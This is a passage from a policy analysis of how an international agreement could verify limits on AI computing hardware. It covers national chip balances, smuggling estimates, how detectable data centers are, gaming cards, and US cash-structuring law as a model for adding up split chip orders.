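A national limit would also have to fall, while the inspectors' counting errors would stay the same. In the example with 10,000 sites, inspectors cannot reliably tell a loss of fewer than 1,600 chips from honest mistakes, even if the sites share no common error. If the computation needed falls to a third each year, a national limit of 5,000 chips would have to drop below 1,600 after a little more than a year.

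## How a national total is counted and how small a site can be found

The 1,600-chip margin in that example comes from registered sites, where inspectors can count the chips directly. A national tolerance also applies to chips that inspectors have not been shown, so they have to work out how many chips the country should have and subtract the ones they can find.

### The balance for one state

In H100-equivalents, and counting from an agreed starting date,

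unaccounted = made + imported − exported − scrapped − found.

"Found" means chips that owners have declared and inspectors have confirmed. Each term depends on a different kind of record.

| Term | Usual record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Made | Chipmakers' production and sales figures | Most companies do not publish exact numbers |
| Imported | Customs declarations | Servers with AI chips share a customs code with ordinary servers |
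| Exported | Customs declarations and export licences | Smugglers mislabel shipments or do not declare them |
| Scrapped | Owners' disposal records | An owner can report a hidden chip as scrap |
| Found | Owners' declarations and site visits | Lists of owners do not show which country the chips are in |

Suppose a country without chip factories has imported 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, exported 150,000 and scrapped 20,000, and inspectors have confirmed 827,000. The balance leaves 3,000 unaccounted for, which is within the tolerance of 5,000 used earlier. Now suppose the records have a standard deviation of 3% for imports, 10% for exports and 25% for scrap. The standard deviation of the balance is then

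√(30,000² + 15,000² + 5,000²) ≈ 34,000.

With errors of this size, a country with nothing missing would exceed the tolerance about 44% of the time, while a country hiding 30,000 chips would pass about 23% of the time. To make false alarms as rare as in the last section's example, inspectors would need to know the balance to within about 1,600 chips, or 0.16% of imports.

### Why trade records disagree

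Factory output is probably the easiest term to improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that chipmakers mostly don't disclose exact sales figures, so researchers estimate them from revenue. Inspectors with access to the factories could count the chips directly.

Imports are harder to count. The American think tank AEI calculates in *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) that the United States must import about 15% of the world's chips of all kinds, on top of the 10% it makes. Yet in 2023 the country reported only $40 billion of chip imports, or 3% of the world total. Most of the rest presumably arrived inside phones, computers and servers, which customs officers record under other headings.

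Countries also record the same shipment differently. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, explain that China records imports by country of origin, whereas Taiwan records exports by the country it ships them to. If a Taiwanese server travels through Malaysia, China records an import from Taiwan and Taiwan records an export to Malaysia. By value, China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan than Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some of these are ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, but the Malaysian and Indonesian shipments averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which suggests that many contained AI chips. The article comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chip supply.

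Epoch AI found a similar gap between Malaysia and China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, the difference would pay for 8,000 servers with 64,000 chips. However, Malaysian servers sold through Hong Kong could also produce such a gap without any smuggling.

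Uncertain delivery times add another error. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, or about 670,000 a month. If inspectors misjudged by a month how long these chips take to reach a data center, their count would be off by about that many, slightly more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling to China through 2025.

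A new US rule should improve the records for some countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes licence requirements that took effect on 19 November 2026 for AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Buyers with US headquarters can be exempt, but the exporter must still report the sale. The licences and reports will identify who bought chips without the need for customs codes, but they will not track what a smuggler does with the chips after delivery.

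### What public sources can count

Epoch AI had not traced 4.5 million chips to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of these to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to everyone else. Researchers can trace most of the stock because a few companies own it. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

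An untraced owner is not evidence that a chip is hidden. The 3.36 million are what remains after researchers subtract the large owners and China, so they include chips that smaller cloud companies operate openly. Any mistake in the subtraction also changes the remainder. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the organisation found it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips. The error had inflated the "Other" category by about 1 million H100-equivalents, which is about as many chips as Koopmanschap and Barten expect would stay unaccounted for after a thorough investigation.

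A national balance also requires knowing which country each chip is in. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't include this, and it can't be reliably inferred from the owner's home country because American cloud companies often build data centers abroad.

These counts end in December 2025 and are already badly out of date. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate holds through 2026, the world stock will exceed 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, and the chips added in 2026 will have more computing capacity than all those sold before.

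Epoch AI released a count by country in October 2026. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is 18%, rather than about 10%, if every chip counts equally, because many of its chips are slow. The researchers relied on customs records, and their task was easier because most of the trade starts in Taiwan, where companies package almost all advanced AI chips.

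The closest thing to a published balance for one state is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

| Source of China's computing power | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
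| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The chips abroad would belong in the balances of the countries that host them, which leaves about 1.8 million in China. ChinaTalk does not subtract worn-out chips. A second ChinaTalk article based its estimate on the work Chinese companies need their chips to do and also arrived at 2.8 million. Its author admits that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel.

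A Chinese government speech put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. An inspector who treated this as China's declaration and ChinaTalk's 1.8 million as the expected total would find 200,000 missing. But the estimated range for smuggled chips alone spans more than a million, so the difference could easily be due to error.

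### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

Epoch AI estimated that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China. It made one estimate from evidence of chips being diverted from the legal supply chain outside China, and another from evidence of dealers reselling them inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip passes through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI added up public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nine tenths of this total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed's missing chips come to about 111,000. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up, assuming that about a quarter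 of smuggling comes to light. That fraction was influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

For resale, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* had found more than 70 distributors in 2024. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers for that year, most selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. It also assumed that about 18% of smuggled chips bypass dealers. The median estimate was 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

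Epoch AI repeatedly drew random values for each uncertain number and averaged the two resulting estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The average has a narrower range than either estimate alone, but the true uncertainty may be larger because some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk adopted that figure, and Epoch AI based its model of dealers on the same study. News of the Supermicro case raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000, an increase of about 14 times the tolerance of 5,000.

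Nanos and colleagues give a higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. At about 1 kW each, that is more than 1.5 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch AI's range, though the figure probably includes chips smuggled in 2026.

Some of the flow moves in quantities too small for any national balance to detect. C4ADS traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth $13.4 million in total. The average shipment was worth $268,000, less than one eight-chip server at the prices above. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought 56 restricted chips in about six months.

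### What can be seen from outside

If inspectors cannot tell from the records whether chips are missing, they can look for sites where the chips might be in use. Koopmanschap and Barten compared how easy it would be to spot facilities of different sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Seen from above | In electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Difficult to conceal | Similar to a large cryptocurrency mine |
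| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a building of this size | Similar to smelters, paper mills and large hospital campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Similar to large hotels and cold stores |
| 100 | 100 kW | Fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | Similar to a great many mid-size businesses |

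Sites become much harder to spot below about 10,000 chips because their cooling equipment changes. Large cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10,000-chip facility fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a big array of towers beside a small building stands out. At 1 MW, the operator can use the same chillers as a hotel, and analysts can no longer tell the two apart in a satellite image.

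Aircraft can photograph details a few centimeters across and capture a building from the side, but they still show only its exterior. A state can also refuse overflights. Electricity records can reveal a load that stays constant day and night, which is unusual for an office but normal for a cold store. Inspectors need the power company's help to get these records, and an operator with its own generators will not appear in them. Satellites and electricity records fail for different reasons, so inspectors can narrow the list of suspected sites by using both.

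Ground sensors can pick up vibration and noise from fans and compressors, even from underground sites. They have to be close to the building, so they can confirm a suspected site but are of little use in a search.

The 10,000 figure is based mainly on one open study of an image classifier, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are weak evidence that small sites are undetectable, since even a method that finds half of them would miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might find smaller facilities and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

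Deliberate concealment could make larger sites hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tried hard enough might hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The only firm limit they give on the size of a hidden cluster is the number of unaccounted chips, about a million, so even a search for large buildings depends partly on the national count.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

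Scher and Thiergart argue that verifiers should track chips rather than search for data centers, because a state could divide its hardware among many clusters of, say, 5,000 chips. Twenty such clusters would hold as many chips as one of the largest facilities in the table. Each would draw about 5 MW, and Clymer's classifier was reliable only above about 10 MW. One such cluster would use up the whole national tolerance of 5,000 chips.

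Tracking chips from the factory does not depend on the size of the building where they end up. If a chip leaves the factory and never reaches a monitored facility, the register has the same gap whether the chip is in a warehouse or a cupboard. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect tracking new chips to remain workable as thresholds fall, although small thefts in transit become more useful to an evader. Searches would then be needed only for chips sold before the agreement.

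Tracking AI chips means accounting for probably over 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. It also requires access to every factory that can make them. In China, that would mean foreign inspectors at Huawei's suppliers, among others.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three of which rely on technology and three on people. Spreading chips across many sites affects the layers differently. Security features built into a chip move with it, but older chips may lack them. Monitoring devices attached to the chips are useful only at sites that inspectors know about, and the cost of installing them rises with the number of sites. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews can still expose sites that are missing from every register.

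### Informants, inspections and location checks

Dispersal can make it harder to keep a secret. Suppose each person who knows about an illegal operation has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

If a team of 40 looks after all the sites, the chance that at least one of them informs falls to 33%. An evader would therefore want unattended sites and technicians who do not know what the machines are for. In a country where informants risk prison, the assumed 1% chance that any one person informs could be far too high.

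The US Senate has passed a bill to encourage reports of chip smuggling. NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026) names Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, as its sponsors. FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, dates the Senate vote to 20 May 2026 and lists no later action. The bill covers violations of American export rules, so it would not protect someone who reports a secret cluster that the US government had built.

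Inspectors could follow up a report with a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice that the host has agreed in advance not to refuse. Random visits would be a poor substitute. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide that draw more than 100 kW. If inspectors visited 500 of 30,000 each year, they would have a 1.7% chance per year of reaching any particular one and about a 29% chance of reaching at least one of twenty hidden clusters. The chance would be lower if the clusters were in buildings that nobody had listed as data centers.

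An inspection also shows only where the chips are that day. One case Epoch AI counts as smuggling is a $120 million order by a broker who called himself William. The order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation.

Location checks could help track chips between visits. In a ping-based check, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 km away, since the signal travels both ways. It could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia, but not in China. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer, as long as nobody has copied its secret key to another machine.

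This precision suits a national count better than a site limit. The check can often show that a chip is still in the right part of the world, but not whether it shares a building with 15 others. It also doesn't work on a chip that its owner has disconnected. Inspectors would have to count any chip that doesn't respond as missing, though some will be broken or switched off.

The proposed Chip Security Act would require location checks for advanced chips that American companies export. A check could be a ping, an inspection or a statement from the company, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives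 told him privately that the company could implement them.

The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a report carried by Senator Banks's office, said that senators planned to add the bill to the annual defence act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that negotiations were continuing in November, with a final text expected in December. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, which would give owners time to move chips before inspectors arrive.

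Even if Congress passes the act, it would supply only part of a national balance. It applies to chips that leave the United States, while about three quarters of the world's AI computing power is inside the country. It also would not cover chips that Chinese companies design and make for use in China.

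## Gaming cards, workstations and the cost of including small owners

Graphics cards in gaming computers do the same kind of arithmetic as data center chips, and millions of people own one. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude these cards from their analysis and leave it to later research whether anyone could use them to break an agreement. The MIRI draft does not exempt them. Counting gaming cards would extend the agreement into people's homes, but leaving them out would let an evader buy chips at an electronics store.

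### How a gaming card compares with a data center chip

Nvidia's fastest gaming card is the RTX 5090, released in early 2025. TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 6000 rumor points to a 2027 launch* suggests its successor will not launch soon. The table compares the RTX 5090 with the H100 and the newer B200. Gaming card figures here and below come from the specifications Nvidia published with the RTX 5090.

| | RTX 5090 | H100 | B200 |
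|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion 16-bit operations per second, fastest mode | 419 | 989 | about 2,250 |
| The same, with running totals kept in 32 bits | 210 | 989 | about 2,250 |
| TPP | 6,704 | 15,824 | about 36,000 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB | about 180 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 1,792 | 3,350 | about 8,000 |
| Link to other chips, both directions (GB per second) | 128 | 900 | 1,800 |
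| Maximum power | 575 W | 700 W | 1,000 W |

By TPP, an RTX 5090 is 6,704 ÷ 15,824 = 0.42 of an H100, but the gap is usually wider in training. Training requires adding up long lists of products, and the gaming card reaches its top speed only if it keeps the running total in 16 bits. Developers usually prefer 32 bits, so that rounding errors don't build up. This halves the card's speed but doesn't slow the H100, so the ratio drops to 0.21. The MIRI draft's formula is based on the bit length of the numbers being multiplied, not the total, so it uses the card's higher speed.

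Officials could also overrate the card by using its advertised speed of 3,352 trillion operations per second. That figure assumes 4-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips half the calculations. The TPP formula excludes the shortcut, and including it would give the card a TPP of 13,408, nearly that of an H100.

The slow links matter most for large models. One card has enough memory to train a model with about 2 billion parameters in the usual way, and anything larger has to be split among several cards. *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 32GB*, a product page from the workstation seller Puget Systems, lists the card's multi-GPU technology as "Not Available", so cards in the same computer have to exchange data through the ordinary expansion slots, at about a seventh of the speed of an H100's links.

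Gaming cards are better suited to running a finished model, which depends largely on how fast the chip can read parameters from memory. Thirty-seven RTX 5090s can together read about 66,000 GB per second, compared with about 54,000 for 16 H100s. They would therefore be more useful for generating attempts in reinforcement learning than for ordinary training, as long as the model fits on one card or a few.

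### How many cards make a covered cluster

Sixteen H100s have a TPP of 253,184, and

253,184 ÷ 6,704 = 37.8.

An owner could therefore have 37 RTX 5090s in one place without registering them, but a 38th would exceed the speed limit. The 38 cards would have 1,216 GB of memory in total, which is within the 1,280 GB memory limit. At full power they would draw about 22 kW, roughly twice as much as 16 H100s.

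The memory limit matters more for older cards and workstation cards. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card built on the same chip as the RTX 5090, has 96 GB of memory.

| Card | TPP | Memory (GB) | Most cards under the speed limit | Most cards under both limits | Speed then, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 32 | 37 | 37 | 15.7 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 24 | 47 | 47 | 15.7 |
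| RTX 5080 | 3,602 | 16 | 70 | 70 | 15.9 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 2,812 | 16 | 90 | 80 | 14.2 |
| RTX 3090 | 2,278 | 24 | 111 | 53 | 7.6 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | about 8,000 | 96 | 31 | 13 | 6.6 |

The last two columns assume that "accelerator memory" in Scher and colleagues' draft includes all the memory on a graphics card. None of these cards has high-bandwidth memory, so if only that kind counts, a design studio could have 31 of the workstation cards without registering, instead of 13. *Article II*, the version of the definition on the website for MIRI's book, has no memory limit.

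Some desktop computers make the wording even harder to apply. Apple sold a 2025 Mac Studio with up to 512 GB of memory shared by its processor and graphics cores. If shared memory counts as accelerator memory, three of these computers with the full 512 GB in a video editor's office would exceed 1,280 GB.

The memory limit has one advantage here. If negotiators measured speed with 32-bit totals, the speed limit alone would allow an owner 75 RTX 5090s. A memory limit that included graphics memory would allow only 40, close to the 37 allowed under the present formula.

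### The export line for gaming cards

US export rules treat gaming cards more leniently than data center chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) lists four measures that the Bureau of Industry and Security uses for AI chips: TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters.

The bureau added a test of purpose in October 2023. The rule can control data center chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they are dense enough, but it controls chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers only from a TPP of 4,800. The RTX 5080, for example, has a TPP of 3,602 on 378 square millimeters, a density of 9.5, which is well above the rule's strictest density threshold of 5.92. Its maker can sell it to gamers in China without a licence, but would have needed one to sell the same chip there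 for data centers.

The RTX 4090's TPP of 5,285 was above the threshold, so Nvidia made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. It did the same in the next generation with the RTX 5090 D, which has a TPP of about 4,750. In August 2025 Nvidia released another version of that card with 24 GB of memory instead of 32 and less memory bandwidth.

A per-chip limit has the same weakness as a per-site limit. A thousand RTX 5090 Ds each fall below the limit but together amount to about 300 H100-equivalents. The bureau's 2026 rule sets a much higher ceiling, a TPP of 21,000, but only to determine which chips officials will consider licensing.

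A fixed performance threshold also covers more gaming cards as they get faster. The total processing performance (TPP) of Nvidia's top gaming card rose from 2,278 to 5,285 and then 6,704 over three generations. The House committee proposes a per-chip threshold that moves with the best chip China can make in quantity, and a national limit that would keep China's total computing power to 10% of America's.

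### How much computing power gamers hold

The 14.2 million or so cards that cryptocurrency miners bought between late 2020 and early 2022 give a partial estimate of the world's stock. If all of these were RTX 3070s, with a TPP of 1,300, they would come to

14.2 million × 1,300 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

If all the miners' cards were RTX 3080s, the total would be 1.7 million. This excludes the cards that gamers bought and all newer cards. Each million RTX 5090s would add 424,000. But some of the miners' cards have since broken, and most have too little memory for large models.

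Even the lower figure is more than 200 times the national tolerance of 5,000 used in earlier examples. About 11,800 RTX 5090s, or one for every 11,000 American households, would use up that tolerance. A national limit in the thousands therefore makes sense only if it excludes cards in private homes.

Hardly anyone could gather this computing power in secret. Folding@home needed a public appeal during a pandemic to reach 280,000 graphics cards, and the machines that trained Pluralis-8B were together only about as fast as 40 H100s. A secret project would more likely buy its cards, and could probably get between a few dozen and a few thousand. At the high end, 2,400 RTX 5090s would equal about 1,000 H100s by TPP and cost around $20 million at late-2026 prices.

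That is still enough to break the MIRI draft's rules. At half their peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic with 32-bit accumulation, 2,400 cards would reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days if slow links didn't reduce their output. If nine tenths of their work were lost, they would need less than eight months. They would also draw 1.4 MW, as much as a small data center.

A single RTX 5090 could break the rule that training needs approval once it reaches 10^22 FLOP. At half its peak speed, the card would reach that threshold in about nine months, or 18 months with the slower totals. The resulting model would be small, and Scher and colleagues consider models trained at that scale innocuous so far. The same card would need at least 76 years to reach the banned level.

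### Signs that AI companies are buying gaming cards

GamesRadar+'s *The GeForce RTX 5090 isn't a "gaming GPU"* refers to AI companies buying the cards "by the pallet". *NVIDIA May Scrap RTX 5090 Production To Feed Surging AI Demand* (Lilly, 2026) reports industry rumours that Nvidia is ending production to keep the chips for AI workstations. Nvidia reportedly denies that the card is finished (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages*), but shops have removed their listings and the price on Amazon has reached $8,500.

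The card launched at $1,999 and its price later rose fourfold, probably not because of demand from gamers alone. But a shortage of memory chips is probably part of the reason, so we can't tell from the price how many cards went to AI companies.

High prices also make gaming cards less attractive to an evader. At $8,500 each, RTX 5090s cost about $20,000 per H100-equivalent by TPP, or $40,000 if training needs the slower, higher-precision accumulation, compared with about $31,000 for an H100 in 2025. At their launch price, the cards would have been much cheaper than an H100 by either measure. Evaders who cannot buy data center chips at all might pay the higher price anyway.

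Hardware news sites have also described workshops in China that refit RTX 4090s for servers. They replace the bulky cooler with a slim one, so that several cards fit side by side, and some double the memory to 48 GB. The MIRI draft's limit would allow 26 of these 48 GB cards in one place, instead of 47 unmodified ones. The model name stays the same, so an inspector would have to test a card to know how much memory it has.

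### The cost of counting everyone

Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s. They conclude that to verify how people use even tens of AI chips, inspectors would have to be sure that nobody had secretly assembled 100 gaming cards. They therefore limit their proposals to computing on the scale of thousands of AI chips. Chips spread over many locations count toward that scale if a single entity controls them. It is less clear whether the organiser of a network of volunteers' gaming computers controls those machines in this sense.

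A register of every card would mostly list people of no interest to inspectors, and it would be wrong about many of them because owners sell cards to strangers, give them to relatives and throw them away. If a register covered the miners' 14.2 million cards and 2% were no longer at their recorded locations, 284,000 cards would be missing, or between 23,000 and 34,000 H100-equivalents. Missing cards from honest gamers would then exceed the tolerance of 5,000 several times over and make the count of data center chips harder to interpret.

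Checking the entries would mean asking people what they keep at home, and checking how they use the cards would mean inspecting their computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". Baker and colleagues say one benefit of leaving small-scale computing alone is that it limits opportunities for government overreach. They also warn that the usual verification methods rely on sampling and approximation, and may not distinguish small violations from noise.

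The political damage is harder to estimate but could be larger. Covering gaming cards would extend the agreement from a few thousand data centers, run by companies with lawyers and compliance staff, to millions of voters, many of whom would learn about it from a form that requires a serial number. If they turned against the agreement, governments could lose the limits on large data centers as well.

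### Ways to spare small owners

Negotiators have at least four options, and they differ most in how they treat a warehouse full of gaming cards.

| Rule | Someone with one or two cards | A warehouse with 2,400 cards | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt gaming cards by type | No duties | No duties | Anyone can gather them freely |
| Exempt small quantities of any chip | No duties | Must register | Inspectors have to find the warehouse |
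| Record sales above one H100-equivalent | No record | A record of each purchase | Second-hand sales and small orders |
| Watch bulk buyers only | No record | A record of large orders | Buyers who split their orders |

Exempting chips by type is simplest for shops and owners, but the exemption then depends on how a company markets a chip rather than what the chip can do.

Exempting small quantities of chips protects nearly every household, but the rules can still apply to harmless businesses. An internet café with 100 gaming computers, each with an RTX 5070 Ti, has 1,600 GB of graphics memory and would have to register. So would a shop with 38 boxed RTX 5090s, because the draft counts chips in the same place even if they aren't connected. Negotiators could exempt unopened stock and let cafés register once, with a short form and no monitoring, unless they buy many more cards.

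Under the draft's "reasonable efforts" to watch sales, the threshold of one H100-equivalent could apply to each chip or to each sale. No gaming card reaches it alone, but an order of three RTX 5090s does, at 1.27 H100-equivalents. Applying the threshold to each sale would catch more evaders, but also many small studios and some enthusiasts. Under either reading, a buyer could collect 38 cards in 19 orders of two without reaching the threshold, unless officials add up purchases over time.

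Monitoring bulk buyers is the most cost-effective option. An evader who wants thousands of cards has to buy from distributors, who already keep invoices, or place many retail orders. Combined with an exemption for small quantities, this monitoring would leave ordinary gamers alone and still bring a warehouse of cards under the agreement. Some evaders would get away with a few dozen cards, but they could also get away with 16 H100s.

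How long that remains acceptable depends on how fast algorithms improve. Even at Scher and colleagues' older estimate of threefold progress a year, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to shrink to a single RTX 5090 in about three years and four months. *Article VIII* of the website version of the draft therefore restricts research on decentralized training and on methods "optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware". Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can hold back any given AI ability indefinitely, and they expect societies to eventually need defences against AI systems that anyone can train.

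## Rules that add up split payments and split chip orders

Officials would have to add orders together to catch a buyer who collects 38 gaming cards in 19 orders of two. American banks have long had to add up cash transactions in the same way. Such rules can go wrong, though. For years, federal agents used the cash rules to take money that people had earned lawfully.

### The cash report and the daily total

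Section 1010.311, included in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification required* (2014), requires a bank to report every deposit, withdrawal or other payment of more than $10,000 in cash to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The bank must first check the identity of the person at the counter and record on whose behalf that person is acting. Writing "known customer" on the form is not enough.

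Section 1010.313, in eCFR's *Aggregation*, treats several transactions as one if the bank knows that they are by or for the same person and the total cash paid in, or the total taken out, exceeds $10,000 in one business day. All of a bank's domestic branches count together. Without this rule, a customer with $11,000 could avoid the report by making two deposits.

| What one customer does | Must a bank file a cash report? |
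|---|---|
| Deposits $6,000 at one branch and $5,000 at another on the same day | Yes, if the bank knows both are for the same person |
| Deposits $6,000 on Saturday and $5,000 on Monday | Yes, on the same condition, because weekend deposits count as Monday's |
| Deposits $6,000 on Monday and $5,000 on Tuesday | No |
| Deposits $6,000 and withdraws $5,000 on the same day | No |
| Deposits $6,000 at one bank and $5,000 at another on the same day | No |

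A bank's computers can easily calculate the daily total, but it catches only payments split within a single day. Someone who deposits $9,500 on each of 250 business days can deposit almost $2.4 million a year without triggering a cash report.

A person can also divide cash among companies. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) builds on an earlier ruling about someone who owned three incorporated businesses, each with its own tax number and bank account, and regularly used one business's account to pay the others' expenses. FinCEN generally lets banks treat separately incorporated businesses as separate persons, even if they share an owner, unless the businesses are not run independently. Paying one company's bills from another's account suggests that the two are not independent.

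### Splitting as a crime, and reports below the threshold

To deal with customers who spread their payments over a longer period, Congress made the splitting itself a crime, known as structuring, in 1986. Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, forbids anyone to structure a transaction, or to attempt or assist it, "for the purpose of evading" the cash report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

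The limits of the daily total do not apply to the crime of structuring, which can involve any amount of cash, at one or more banks, on one or more days, according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with four banking regulators. All three cases marked "No" in the table could therefore be crimes. The deposits are illegal because of the reason for dividing them, even if the money was obtained legally.

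A bank usually cannot see why a customer split a payment, but it may suspect the reason. Section 1020.320, in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, requires banks to report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. The duty covers transactions that add up to at least $5,000 if the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a customer designed them to avoid a report. The bank normally has 30 days to file after it notices the facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect.

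The amount of suspicion this requires has been a burden for banks and customers. FinCEN and the other regulators clarified in October 2025 that deposits at or near $10,000 are not enough by themselves to require a report. They also said banks need not record why they decided against reporting, or separately review a customer after each report. In September 2026 the Treasury was considering higher thresholds for both kinds of report and an allowance for how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

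### What prosecutors must prove

The Supreme Court has considered whether someone who splits a payment to avoid a report is guilty if they didn't know that doing so was illegal. The defendant, Waldemar Ratzlaf, lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno, Nevada, casino in October 1988. The casino gave him a week to pay, and he came back with $100,000 in cash. After the casino told him it would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each.

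Ratzlaf plainly meant to avoid the reports. The dispute was over the word "willfully" in the penalty provision that then applied to structuring. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*, the federal appeals courts agreed until 1993 that prosecutors did not have to prove a defendant knew structuring was illegal. Then one of those courts, the First Circuit, decided that a defendant must have violated a known legal duty or recklessly disregarded it. In *Ratzlaf v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1994) settled the disagreement by holding, five votes to four, that the government must prove the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful.

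Congress responded in September 1994 by giving the structuring statute its own penalty clause, which omits the word "willfully". Prosecutors still have to show that the defendant knew about the reporting requirement and split the money to avoid it, but they no longer have to show that the defendant knew splitting was a crime.

### Money seized from lawful businesses

The purpose requirement protected defendants in criminal trials better than it protected people's savings. Civil forfeiture lets the government take property it connects with an offence without convicting the owner, or even charging anyone. Agents could find a series of deposits just under $10,000, seize the whole account and leave the owner to explain the deposits.

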